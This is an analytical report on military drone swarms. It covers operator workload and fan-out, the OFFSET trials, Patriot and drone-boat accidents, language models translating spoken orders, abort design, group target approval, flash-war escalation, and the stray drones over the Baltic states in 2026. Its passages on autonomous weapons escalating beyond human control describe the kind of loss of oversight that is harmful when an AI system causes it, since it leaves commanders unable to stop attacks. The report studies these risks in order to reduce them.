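Several designs let people set limits for the whole swarm while the drones decide how to act within them. DARPA's programme allows swarm-wide rules as long as software on each agent applies them without a permanent central authority. Giacomossi and colleagues propose a safety monitor that works in a similar way, and they require it to be engineered to a higher standard than the coordination software.

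Horaira's results offer some evidence for this approach. Each simulated drone had a separate filter that blocked movements too close to its neighbours, whatever position it was trying to reach. All 720 test runs ended in collisions with the filter off, and none did with it on. Across all the experiments, drones overlapped briefly in five of the 21,088 runs of his controller, four of them with crowded swarms of 150 or 300 drones. The filter made forming the picture 14 to 23% slower.

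A drone can measure its own distance to a neighbour. It can also enforce a time limit by counting down on an internal clock and ending its attack even if no message arrives. An area limit is less reliable because false navigation signals can shift it for every drone at once. A simple local check for whether a truck is a lawful target is much harder to write, and one that uses the same recognition model would repeat that model's mistakes.

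Commanders can also limit how many drones they risk at once. A commander who sends 100 drones in four groups of 25 can hold back the other 75 if the first group does something unintended. This would not catch a fault that appears only late in a mission, and four small attacks would be easier to defend against than one large one. But holding drones back does not depend on software, a radio link or a key, because they have not yet been launched.

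## One operator commanding many weapons

One person may have to decide whether to launch the next 25 drones while watching the first 25. Armed forces want each operator to command more vehicles, since a swarm does little to reduce staffing if every drone needs its own pilot. How many drones one person can handle depends on how much attention each needs, and especially on whether many need it at once.

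### From steering to setting goals

A swarm operator mostly sets goals, areas and limits and leaves the steering to software. DARPA tested this approach in OFFSET (Offensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a programme of six field exercises at US Army urban training sites that ended in November 2021.

*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) describes the system that one of OFFSET's two teams used. The commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed the site as a model on a table, and gave orders such as surveying the outside of a building. For each order, the commander could pick individual vehicles or a labelled group, or let a central program called the dispatcher choose. The team also wrote mission plans in advance, and the commander released each phase with a single signal.

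Orders can be even less specific. *Ergodic Specifications for Flexible Swarm Control* (2020) describes a method in which a user marks areas of interest on a tablet. The drones then coordinate so that the time they spend in each area matches its priority. Researchers took the method to an OFFSET exercise.

This saves the operator a lot of work, but an operator who marks the wrong street misdirects every drone that receives the order.

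### The fan-out estimate

Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, use that word for the number of robots one person can operate at once. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2014) gives the usual estimate:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a robot can manage alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person needs to restore that performance. If a drone can manage alone for 300 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of attention, the operator can help 30 others before returning to it, so the fan-out, the number of drones one operator can handle, is 31.

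The estimate assumes that the drones are independent and need help at different times. If a shared fault makes all 31 need help at once, the operator reaches the last one after 30 × 10 = 300 seconds, or five minutes. The average wait is two and a half minutes. A shared fault may also be harder to fix than a routine problem. If each drone takes a minute, the last one waits half an hour.

Giving the operator fewer drones helps. With 15, the last drone waits 140 seconds, and on a normal day the operator is busy only about half the time. But anyone trying to save on staff is likely to see that spare time as waste.

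Shortening the interaction time raises the fan-out, the number of drones one operator can handle. At two seconds per drone, one person could handle 151. That is useful for clearing navigation errors, but it gives the operator two seconds to decide whether a drone should attack.

The estimate also shows why large swarms need group orders. If one person attended to 100 drones in turn, for ten seconds each, every drone would have to operate without attention for 16.5 minutes between turns. The batteries in OFFSET's flying drones lasted 10 to 20 minutes, so each drone would have received about one ten-second turn per flight.

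### Workload in the OFFSET trials

Adams and colleagues answer the question in their paper's title with "Yes!". The swarms grew from up to 55 flying and 30 ground vehicles in the third exercise to up to 139 flying and 44 ground vehicles in the last, plus simulated vehicles. According to Roque's *DARPA hosting final drone swarm demo in November*, DARPA had asked each team to have one person control 100 vehicles in 2020, then 200 in the final exercise.

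The evidence that one person can command 100 real robots is weaker than the title suggests. On 16 November 2021, one commander sent out 74 different real vehicles in 35 minutes. The count reached 103 only after the team added 30 simulated vehicles. Two days later the team deployed 110 vehicles, but two commanders shared the work. Even so, 74 is far more than one person could have steered individually.

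The researchers estimated the commanders' workload every five seconds from heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and background noise, on a scale where 60 or more counted as overload. Over 12 shifts, 377 of 12,181 estimates were in overload, or 3.1% (the paper gives 3.2%). The overloads came in clusters:

| Period | Conditions | Estimates in overload |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 shifts | Mixed | 3.1% |
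| 16 November, first 35 minutes | Mass launch in front of visitors | 16.2% |
| 16 November, rest of the shift | More routine | 4.7% |
| 17 November, midday shift | Network failures and high wind | 6.1% |

These figures are rough. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers estimated visual workload, probably a large part of the job, from a model of someone supervising a single aircraft. Stress seems to have inflated the estimates of physical effort. Only two people served as commanders, and both had helped develop the system, so an ordinary soldier would probably have found the work harder.

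The longest overload lasted four minutes and fifteen seconds, on 17 November, while the shared radio network was failing. Later in that shift, the team launched its drones in the strongest gusts it had worked in. Almost immediately, drones of one older model began falling, most likely because the wind tilted them further than their settings allowed. The commander's display was receiving no position data, so the commander could not give new orders. About six minutes after launch, the commander began trying to recall the drones, while colleagues asked for the recall order to go out.

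A network fault thus left the operator unable to deal with a fault in the drones. The fan-out estimate doesn't account for either kind of fault. On another occasion, the team kept giving orders while the position data lagged by at least half a minute, which one commander described as "flying blind."

Letting the dispatcher choose vehicles could also be hazardous. When it began assigning real and simulated drones to the same orders, one commander had to pick out the simulated ones by hand, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew. Both commanders found choosing individual vehicles a burden, and one said it left no attention for higher-level tasks.

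Printed tags stood for enemies, civilians and explosives, and software looked up what each tag meant, so the swarm had no real targets to judge. The team had tried live video in earlier exercises but found it of little use outdoors, because the images were poor and drones often lost contact. The trials are good evidence that one trained person can move a large swarm around a town, but they provide almost no evidence about whether that person could also check its targets.

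The commander also had help from team members who ran the dispatcher, watched for safety problems and changed batteries. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) lists five roles in an OFFSET team, including a commander who set the mission, an operator, and an engineer responsible for the swarm's health. When two commanders shared the swarm, the one whose workload the researchers measured had no overloads. The other felt busier than before, partly from having to keep a colleague informed.

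### Trials since OFFSET

Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, tested how changes in the number of drones affect the operator. Their 34 participants watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished partway through, and the participants had to name its colour and rate their workload.

Changing the number of drones by two or four from one clip to the next made no clear difference to accuracy, but accuracy was lower after jumps of eight or more than when the number stayed the same. Some participants described sudden increases as stressful. An operator who takes over a colleague's drones in a battle would face such a jump. However, the participants were members of the public doing a simple task that software could mostly do for them.

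The study also cites research in which operators wanted to inspect individual robots to diagnose faults, even when a summary display reduced their workload. A display that hides the individual drones may therefore work well in normal operation but make faults harder to diagnose.

Recent flight tests have been smaller than OFFSET. Janes reports a test in Britain on 28 April 2026 of an eight-vehicle swarm that AI would control in real operations, while humans would decide on any lethal force. The Pentagon's Orchestrator contest may eventually provide better evidence about mixed fleets. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports that the department said on 19 November 2026 that it would publish the results when the contest ends. Nobody appears to have published workload measurements for a person approving attacks by a large armed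 swarm.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Operators can also fail when they have very little to do. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing everyone aboard. CNAS (2017) attributes the shootdowns to a complex mix of human and machine failures.

The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The crew fired under self-defence rules, according to the Australian Army's professional journal The Cove. Such a missile would have been heading for the battery itself, so waiting for confirmation would have seemed dangerous.

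Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's judgement without enough checking, and here the Army had encouraged it. MIT Technology Review reports that a Pentagon task force found that the batteries operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. The designers had planned for heavy missile attacks, in which a crew that stopped to question each alarm might respond too late. The system for identifying friendly aircraft also performed very poorly, and the batteries had little or no contact with the radar planes tracking those aircraft.

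The war differed from the one the designers had expected. Its first 30 days included 41,000 aircraft sorties and nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriots might have had to counter, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. Suppose the software recognised all nine attacks but mistook one sortie in 1,000 for a missile. It would raise 41 false alarms and nine true ones, so 82% of its alarms would be wrong even though it classified 99.9% of the aircraft correctly. A swarm searching for a few launchers among thousands of trucks would have the same problem.

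The F/A-18 case also involved mode confusion, in which people think a machine is in one mode when it is in another. Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) describes how an officer ordered the launchers made ready as a precaution after a false missile track appeared. Nobody ordered them to fire, but the system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready.

Commanders then barred crews from putting the launchers in fully automatic mode, according to The National Interest's *Fact*. That was sensible for a battery facing few missiles, but one person commanding a hundred drones cannot switch to manual control. The remaining options are to stop the drones, launch fewer or bring in more operators.

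Training can reduce automation bias. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares the Army's Patriot with the Navy's AEGIS, another air-defence system, and concludes that organisations can use the same technology in very different ways. A force that wants its operators to question a swarm has to give them time to do so, and must not punish them for doubts that turn out to be unfounded.

### The towed boat of June 2025

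Confusion over modes also explains much of the Navy accident in which a drone boat capsized the vessel towing it. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* first reported the accident and placed it in Channel Islands Harbor Marina, California, at about 3:28 p.m. on 23 June 2025. The Navy said the drone had received an "inadvertent command" that turned its engine on, but did not answer when asked whether a person or a technical fault had caused the command.

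Katrina Manson's book, which Isegoria excerpts, fills in most of the sequence:

1. Support boats were towing the drones out to sea with their engines in neutral and their autonomy off. Crews were supposed to enable autonomy only when the drones were far enough out.
2. An operator on the dock accidentally sent one drone a message that disabled the safety lock on its autonomy mode.
3. The drone switched to that mode. Its software required it to stay 80 metres from every other object, so it accelerated away from the towboat while still tied to it.
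4. It swerved from side to side in front of the towboat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. He had no way of taking control of the drone.
5. The drone turned back towards the overturned boat at speed. Another captain steered his own vessel into its path, and a third boat pulled the first captain out.

All this took three minutes. The captain escaped serious injury.

Keeping 80 metres away from other vessels is a good rule in open water, but a boat on a towline could not obey it. The software apparently could not recognise that the boat was under tow. Manson explains what unlocked the autonomy mode but not what then switched it on, and nobody knows why the drone turned back. Jeans reports that both software failures and human error contributed, so the operator on the dock should not take all the blame.

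Engineers then added a physical button to block accidental commands and made the boats display their mode prominently. Both changes help the people closest to the danger, who previously could not see or change what the drone was doing. The button also stops a mistake at a control station from activating a boat that someone nearby has locked. This protection would matter more if an operator had selected a whole group, because one mistake could then unlock every boat under tow.

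### Spoken orders

Software for the Orchestrator contest has to turn a commander's spoken, typed or touch commands into instructions for machines, according to the Defense Innovation Unit's launch announcement (DIU, 2026). Orders are supposed to state the desired effects, constraints, timing and priorities.

Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* (2026) quotes example commands from the guidance for companies. "Place crafts 1-5 in echelon left" is fairly easy to translate because it names the vehicles and a standard formation. Another example tells vehicles to hold position and wait "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". A human subordinate would probably ask what counts as a threat, where the line is and what to do once something crosses it, but the software has to decide these things itself.

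OpenAI's technology would only translate commanders' spoken orders into digital instructions, two people told Bloomberg for *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026). They said it would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or have authority over targeting. The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* adds that several defence officials wanted to limit generative AI to translation. SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI are also competing, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* (2026). These accounts date from February 2026 and rely on unnamed sources. Companies' roles may have changed since.

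A language model limited to translating a commander's orders can still change who gets attacked, although the limit removes some risks, particularly that of the model choosing targets itself. Suppose a commander says, "Search both sides of the river, but attack only on the north bank." If the software drops the restriction or applies it to the wrong bank, it sends the whole fleet a valid instruction that the commander never gave. Authentication would not catch the error, because the instruction did come from the control station.

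Readback is the standard protection against misheard orders in aviation, where a pilot repeats an instruction and the controller corrects any mistake. A swarm's software should read back the instructions it is about to send, because repeating the commander's words would not reveal an error in translating them. If the software has the wrong coordinates for Line Bravo, a readback in words will still use the right name, but a map showing the line, the permitted area and the selected vehicles would reveal the mistake.

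If the software mistranslates one order in 100 and the commander notices nine out of ten mistakes at readback, one order in 1,000 goes out wrong. A tired commander who has already confirmed 200 correct readbacks that day would probably notice fewer, since automation bias applies here too. Confirmation works better if the software requires it only for orders that could do serious harm, such as adding a target area or releasing weapons.

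OFFSET provides a small example of such a check. On 17 November, the commander asked colleagues to verify that a mission plan meant for simulated vehicles would not also launch the real ones in the staging area, and waited for their answer before releasing the plan.

### What an abort order needs

Having one operator helps most with an abort order, because the operator can send a single message to every drone instead of dealing with them one by one. But the order succeeds only if the operator notices the mistake in time, the message arrives, and each drone accepts it and can still do something harmless.

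Suppose a drone begins its final approach 600 metres from the target at 30 metres per second, so it arrives in 20 seconds. If the operator takes eight seconds to notice a mistake, four to decide and two to send the order, the drone receives it with six seconds and 180 metres left, which may be enough to turn away. If the position data were 30 seconds old, as in OFFSET, the operator would not see the approach begin until ten seconds after the explosion.

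The recall on 17 November suggests that an abort should also work when the operator's display fails, since a failing display is a likely reason to abort. The abort should therefore have its own simple control that works without current position data and without the operator selecting individual vehicles. Language software should also act on a commander's shouted "stop" without first asking the commander to confirm a readback.

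After an abort order, the drones also need somewhere safe to go and a way to get there without colliding, and an armed drone that breaks off still carries its explosive. Drones that the order doesn't reach fall back on their link-loss behaviour, so designers have to plan the abort and link-loss behaviours together. Each drone should acknowledge the order, and the display should show which ones have not. The Orchestrator guidance similarly requires realistic information about communications to avoid "false assumptions of control".

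### Approving a group of targets

One human approval can cover many targets. In the Pentagon's swarm exercise on 8 January 2026, a leader drone and three attack drones struck three simulated tanks almost simultaneously. The narrator of the official video said the leader drone would identify what to hit. Auterion, whose software coordinated the drones, told Breaking Defense that a human operator had designated the targets and left the details to the AI.

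These descriptions may be compatible, for example if the leader drone found the tanks and the operator then confirmed them. The difference is still important. An operator who looks at three tanks and selects all three has judged each target, even if one command starts the attack. But if the operator approves only a category and a place, such as "tanks in this area", the software decides which objects to target.

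A list of detections with a single "approve all" button falls between the two. Looking at 30 targets for ten seconds each takes five minutes. An operator who approves the list after 20 seconds has spent an average of two-thirds of a second on each, and has probably checked little more than the number of targets. If the recognition software is right about each target 95% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that all 30 are correct is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%, so about four lists in five would contain at least one mistake. If the errors are correlated, the mistakes are concentrated in fewer lists, with more in each.

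Commanders have long attacked groups without studying every target, as supporters of group approval can fairly point out. An officer who orders artillery fire on an armoured column has evidence that the vehicles belong to the same force, because they are in one place and moving together. A swarm's list may instead contain 30 trucks scattered across a district with nothing in common except the label the software gave them.

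Whether or not the law requires a separate judgement for each target, approving a group of targets counts as judging each one only if the operator has time to examine every target, has evidence beyond the software's label, and can reject one without cancelling the rest. The approval must also apply only to the targets the operator saw. If an approved truck drives away and the planning software reassigns its drone to another truck nearby, nobody has judged the new target.

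## How swarm failures could escalate a conflict

If a swarm attacks a truck that no person assessed as a target, and the truck belongs to another country's army, the mistake can become a crisis between governments. A swarm could also cross a border because of a navigation error, or keep attacking after a ceasefire because it never received the order to stop. No swarm failure is known to have started or widened a war, so the evidence consists of arguments, wargames and incidents with drones that were not shown to be swarms.

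### From accident to retaliation

An accident has to pass through several steps before it leads to a larger conflict:

1. A fault, a deception or a mistaken order makes the drones do something their commander did not intend, such as attacking across a border.
2. The opponent reads the act as deliberate.
3. The opponent responds before the other side's leaders can find out what happened and explain it.
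4. That response sets off further responses, some of them automatic.

Automation can make escalation much more likely even if swarm accidents become no more frequent. Suppose, using invented figures, that 20 accidents happen in a year and the opponent mistakes one in ten for a deliberate attack. It responds to one in ten of those before an explanation arrives, and one in ten of its responses sets off a further round. The expected number of escalating crises is 20 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.02 a year, or one every 50 years. If automation raises the last two rates to one half, the expected number becomes 20 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5 a year, or one every two years.

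Correlated failure also makes an accident look more deliberate. If a faulty software update sends thirty drones across a border together, they look like an attack, whereas a single drone would look lost.

### Flash war

Scharre calls escalation at machine speed a "flash war", after the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when high-speed trading programs played an essential part in a sudden collapse of American share prices. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he asked whether armed machines on two sides could react to one another in the same way, too fast for people to control. Stock exchanges have circuit breakers that suspend trading when prices move too quickly, but he noted in an article excerpted by CNAS (2018) that "battlefields lack these fail-safes".

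Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, describe how a flash war could begin. In their scenario, two swarms are close together during a severe political crisis, and each side's software has a split second to determine whether the other is attacking. A glint of sunlight that looks like a rocket flame, a sudden manoeuvre or a simple malfunction could make one swarm fire, and the other would react. They argue that nobody could test this interaction in advance or foresee all its outcomes.

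In a harmless case from 2011, two booksellers' pricing programs reacted to each other on Amazon until an out-of-print biology textbook cost $23.7 million. The price took weeks to climb that high, and one of the sellers eventually stepped in.

Whether such a loop grows depends on how forcefully each side responds as well as how fast. Suppose each side's software takes half a second to answer the other, so they exchange 20 responses in ten seconds. If each response uses 20% more force than the last, the twentieth is about 38 times the size of the original act (1.2²⁰). If each uses 20% less, the twentieth is about 1% of it. If the two sides follow different rules, the exchange grows when the product of their factors is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. For example, if one side answers with 50% more force and the other with 40% less, each round of two responses multiplies the force by 1.5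 × 0.6 = 0.9, and the exchange dies down. One side's restraint can therefore be enough to prevent escalation, but neither side knows the other's rule.

Physical limits also weaken the comparison with share trading. A price can change in a millisecond, but a drone flying at 30 metres per second needs 100 seconds to cover three kilometres, and a swarm eventually runs out of drones. A flash war between drones is most plausible where the forces are very close. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that fighting at this speed along an entire front might be several decades away, though that may underestimate how quickly AI is advancing.

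The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law suggests that militaries adopt circuit breakers like those that pause trading in financial markets. Altmann and Sauer point out, however, that states have no authority above them to enforce shared rules. A military could build a pause into its own software, but that would be risky if the other side's software did not pause too.

Militaries might give up human checks even if they dislike the idea. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, said that the United States would not delegate lethal authority to machines, but that a competitor might be more willing to do so and force the United States to reconsider. Scharre calls the result an arms race in speed.

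The political scientist Michael Horowitz examined this pressure in a 2019 article, *When Speed Kills*. GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills* summarises a talk in which he focused on how autonomous weapons speed up operations and reduce human control over battlefield decisions. At an event described in NTI's *Risky Business*, he noted that machine speed can bring a quicker victory but also a quicker defeat. A government that fears losing within hours has more reason to strike first, or to let local commanders act without asking permission.

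Speed could also make a war harder to end. CNAS (2021) warns that people might lose control of escalation if combat outpaced them.

### Guessing what the other side meant

In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that five American nuclear missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, did not entirely trust the system because it was new. He also thought that a country starting a nuclear war would launch far more than five missiles. He called the ground radar crews, who saw nothing. By his own account, he still thought the odds of a real attack were about even, but he correctly reported a malfunction.

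Scharre told 80,000 Hours that an automated system in Petrov's place would have done whatever its programmers had told it to. That is less obviously true of current AI models, which could probably work out that an attack with only five missiles made no sense. But Petrov would have lost one of his best reasons for doubt if the system had reported hundreds of missiles. Similarly, a fault shared by a whole swarm would look more like a real attack than a fault in a single weapon would.

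Petrov also had a little time. In other Cold War false alarms, people could check because, as Altmann and Sauer note, a ballistic missile took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive and a bomber took hours. Two swarms facing each other across a border might leave less than two minutes to check.

Engineers often need days or months to find the software fault behind an accident, so a government may not know within an hour why its swarm attacked. It can still say that it did not order the attack, but a government that had ordered it would probably say the same.

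Commanders often rely on subordinates to interpret vague orders in a crisis. Scharre gives the example of an order to use force in self-defence without starting a war. A soldier may not know exactly what that means but can make a reasonable judgement about the situation. Scharre is unsure whether AI systems would understand the consequences as well as a soldier would.

Software might also misread an attempt to de-escalate. Burgess Laird, in RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), imagines one side reducing its attacks to signal restraint or make room for talks. Weapons programmed to exploit every tactical opportunity might treat the lull as a chance to advance. People misread such signals too, but they can at least consider whether the lull is a signal.

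### Fears for nuclear forces

Laird's most serious scenario is set in the Baltic region around 2030. NATO is trying to expel a Russian invasion force and uses swarms against air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania. Russia's nuclear forces rely on some of the same air defence and command networks. Russian leaders might conclude that NATO was preparing to destroy their nuclear weapons, and feel pressure to use them while they still could.

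NATO's attack in this scenario is deliberate, but a shared fault could cause the same alarm. If false navigation signals diverted a whole swarm from an ordinary air-defence battery to an early-warning radar, Russian commanders would see many drones hit part of their nuclear warning system at once.

Johnson argued in *AI, Drone Swarming, and Escalation Risks in Future Warfare* (2020) that swarms increase the risk of such "use-them-or-lose-them" situations. He also worried that states would deploy unreliable weapons. In a related article, *Artificial Intelligence*, he emphasizes perception. He accepts that experts disagree about whether drones could find well-hidden submarines, since sensors and batteries limit them. But he argues that a government will trust its rival less if it merely believes that its nuclear forces have become vulnerable.

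Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, is more sceptical. Even if an attacker locates a mobile missile launcher, it may move before a weapon arrives, and the attacker would have to find and hit many launchers at once. He thinks the risk depends above all on how confident a state is that its nuclear forces could survive an attack and retaliate. A confident state has little reason to take dangerous risks with AI, but a less confident one may automate its warning systems or delegate authority to launch.

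Horowitz admits there is too little evidence to settle the question. Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb is the closest real case. In June 2025, Ukrainian drones hit Russian bombers, including types that can carry nuclear weapons, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. That is some evidence against the most alarming predictions. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia had no reason to think the attack was preparation for a nuclear strike.

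### What wargames have found

The research organisation RAND ran the best-known wargame on this subject and described it in a 2020 report, *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*. In the scenario, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to counterbalance China, the dominant power in the region, and all sides had autonomous systems. The designers wanted to know whether decisions made at machine speed could cause a conflict to escalate just as fast.

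In a RAND game, machines escalated in ways that people did not expect and could not manage, lead author Yuna Wong said in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). The escalation led to human deaths in the game, which Wong said changed how it went from then on. Her team had wondered beforehand whether robots might simply destroy one another without anyone caring.

The players also signaled resolve by changing how autonomous their systems were. This is worrying because each side gives its machines the most autonomy when a mistake would do the most harm. The opponent also cannot see a software setting, so it may miss the signal and notice only that the machines are behaving more aggressively.

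RAND calls the study exploratory. One game cannot show whether the same crisis would have escalated with crewed forces. The autonomous weapons were also hypothetical, so the result partly reflects what people assumed about them.

*Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, similarly criticises the whole debate for relying on literature reviews, scenarios and illustrative games. CSIS sought better evidence in 2023 with a randomised experiment. The 29 players, each with at least ten years of national security experience, played Green State, which was defending an ally against a nuclear-armed rival, Purple State. One group received an estimate of Purple's AI capabilities, while for the other group those capabilities were unknown. Purple followed a script that escalated over three rounds.

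In the opening round, each player chose three responses from a list of 24. There was no statistically significant difference between the two groups' choices, and no player relied on military measures alone. Players in both groups looked for ways to talk to the rival's leaders, and the group that did not know Purple's capabilities made more diplomatic contact. CSIS concluded that the finding contradicts the view that AI is inherently escalatory.

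That conclusion is too strong. With about 15 players in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only a very large difference, such as 25% of one group choosing a measure against 75% of the other. The groups also differed only in what they knew about the rival's AI, and the experiment did not include software exchanging attacks within seconds. It is reasonable evidence that experienced officials try to slow a crisis down, but it provides very little evidence about what happens if their weapons act too quickly for them to do so.

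Later work has focused on preventing incidents. Breaking Defense described a 2024 exercise about a crisis in the South China Sea, in which the United States and China both deployed large numbers of uncrewed boats, submarines and aircraft. The exercise grew out of an effort to develop confidence-building measures. A related report, CNAS (2024), proposed such measures mainly to avoid dangerous incidents. No published experiment appears to have set two independently built swarms against each other to test whether their software would escalate a conflict.

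### Stray drones over the Baltic states and Finland

Incidents in 2026 tested how governments react when armed drones turn up where they should not be. By spring, Ukraine was launching drones at Russian oil facilities near St Petersburg almost every day. The route runs close to Lithuania, Latvia, Estonia and Finland, all NATO members.

On 23 March a Ukrainian drone crashed in Lithuania, probably after going off course during an attack on the Russian oil terminal at Primorsk. Lithuanian radar had not detected it, according to *The Baltic states respond to incidents involving Ukrainian drones* (Hyndle-Hussein, Chmielewski and Tarociński, 2026). Two days later, one drone crashed in Latvia and another hit the chimney of Estonia's Auvere power plant, without disrupting the electricity supply.

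Two more drones came down in south-eastern Finland on 29 March, and Ukraine formally apologised. Meduza's *Ukrainian drones keep straying into Baltic and Finnish airspace* (2026) also reports that border guards found another on a frozen lake on 1 April.

Latvia suffered the worst political damage. On 7 May two Ukrainian drones entered from Russia, and one struck an empty oil storage tank at Rēzekne, nearly 50 kilometres from the border. Nobody had stopped them, and the government came under heavy criticism a few months before an election. The defence minister, Andris Sprūds, left office on 10 May. Meduza reports that he resigned, while *NATO planes down suspected Ukrainian drone over Estonia* (Hallam, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Evika Siliņa sacked him. Siliņa then lost a coalition partner and her majority, and announced on 14 May that she would resign. The drones set off the crisis,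 but the ruling parties' earlier arguments about security also contributed to it.

The next day, a drone warning closed Helsinki Airport for several hours and fighter jets took off. Finnish authorities at first reported that at least one drone had entered the country's airspace, but the armed forces later said that none had.

On 19 May a NATO jet shot down a drone over Estonia for the first time. The drone, probably Ukrainian, entered from Russia at about noon, and a Romanian F-16 on a training flight destroyed it with one missile at 12:14. Air surveillance crews were already tracking the drone when it crossed the border, and the military identified it visually before the jet fired, according to the Estonian Defence Forces' *Romanian fighter jet downed a UAV in Estonian airspace* (2026). Ukraine apologised to Estonia.

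### Did Russia steer them?

The Estonian military said the incident took place amid heavy Russian jamming and spoofing. Ukraine's foreign ministry accused Russia of redirecting the drones into the Baltic states on purpose.

There is good evidence of Russian interference, which probably explains most of the stray drones, but much weaker evidence that Russia chose where they went. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Baltic Drone incidents and Russian Narratives* calls claims of systematic takeover and redirection "likely exaggerated" and considers navigation errors more plausible in most cases. It also notes that relatively few of the hundreds of drones launched towards north-western Russia went astray.

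Drones flying near a border can easily cross it by accident. If a drone flies parallel to a border 20 kilometres away and its heading is off by ten degrees towards the border, it will cross after about 115 kilometres without Russia having to guide it there. Ukraine has an obvious interest in blaming Russia, as do Baltic governments that want their voters to keep supporting Ukraine, but the accusation could still be true.

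Russia explained the incidents very differently. On the day of the Estonian shootdown, its foreign intelligence service, the SVR, claimed that Ukrainian drone troops were already at Latvian military bases. It added that the locations of Latvia's "decision-making centers" were well known, according to Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine's strikes inside Russia became a headache for its NATO allies* (2026). Dmitry Medvedev, the former Russian president, suggested that the Baltic states invoke Article 5, NATO's collective defence clause, against Ukraine.

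Ukraine, Latvia and Estonia denied the Russian claim that Ukraine had permission to attack through Baltic airspace, and Meduza found no independent confirmation of it. If Russia had believed the claim and attacked a Latvian base, a navigation error could have led to a war with NATO.

### More shootdowns and more uncertainty

The incidents continued into the autumn. NATO jets shot down a drone over eastern Latvia on 14 August, and AFP's *NATO jets shoot down drone over eastern Latvian airspace* reported that its origin was under investigation. On 1 September, Estonia detected about a dozen drones near its border during a large Ukrainian attack. One flew towards the city of Narva but turned back, and another entered the country half an hour later. Myronyshena (2026) reports in *Estonia, Romania report drone incursions amid Russian and Ukrainian aerial attacks* that jets took off but did not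 fire, and that there was no damage.

The first shootdown over Lithuania followed on 15 September. The drone had probably come from Belarus and had flown past the edges of populated areas for about half an hour. According to ABC News' *NATO jets shoot down drone over Lithuania and Russian ship fires flares* (2026), bomb-disposal experts found explosives on it, and officials said they needed to investigate further before commenting on its origin. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen nevertheless described the incident as part of a pattern of Russian aggression. She may have been right, but her statement shows that a leader can attribute intent before an investigation is finished.

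On 11 November at least four drones strayed into the Baltic states during another Ukrainian attack. People in parts of all three countries received warnings to take shelter, and no injuries were reported (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026, *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes*). Euronews' *NATO jets twice tried and failed to shoot down a drone* (2026) places the failed attempts over Lithuania.

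The uncertainty remained at the end of the month. On 27 November a drone briefly entered Latvia, which sent up an interceptor drone and jets. The Latvian military did not say whose drone it was or whether anyone had destroyed it, according to Cole (2026), in *Two NATO states sound drone alert, scramble fighter jets*.

### What the incidents test

Nobody has shown that these drones were a swarm. They probably had a shared weakness, because they flew similar routes through the same Russian interference, but there is no evidence that they coordinated or passed errors to one another. The incidents are therefore a test of how governments respond to stray drones, and the result was fairly encouraging because they did not lead to open war between Russia and NATO.

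People had time to think in every case. The Estonian shootdown came about 15 minutes after the drone crossed the border, long enough to identify it by eye. An automatic defence that fired back at the supposed source of an attack would have acted without this human check, and at Helsinki it might have responded to an intrusion that never happened.

The Baltic governments also had unusually good reasons to forgive. Most of the drones that investigators identified belonged to Ukraine, a friendly country, which admitted the mistakes, apologised and offered to send experts. A Ukrainian official told the Kyiv Independent that Ukraine was in daily contact with the Baltic states. India and Pakistan, or the United States and China, would find it much harder to believe each other's explanations.

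Stray drones can help an enemy by dividing allies, even if nobody retaliates. Governments friendly to Ukraine lost patience with it over such incidents. Poland's defence minister said in May that Ukraine "must be more precise", and Estonia publicly urged it to tighten control of its drones. Toomas Hendrik Ilves, a former Estonian president, worried that further incidents would erode support for Ukraine.

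None of the reported crashes in the Baltic states or Finland killed anyone. A drone that hit a full oil tank or a block of flats would have put far more pressure on the government concerned, and dozens of drones arriving at once would have been harder to dismiss as strays.

### When nobody is on board

Losing a drone does not kill a pilot, which can make it easier for a government to avoid retaliating. Two incidents between Turkey and Russia in 2015 offer a rough comparison. In October, Turkish forces shot down a drone near the Syrian border. US officials believed it was Russian, but Moscow said all its drones were operating normally, and there was little further reaction. In November, Turkish jets shot down a crewed Russian bomber, one of its two crew died, and Russia imposed economic sanctions on Turkey. The reactions may have differed partly because Russia could deny owning the drone,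 which it could not do with a bomber whose pilot had died.

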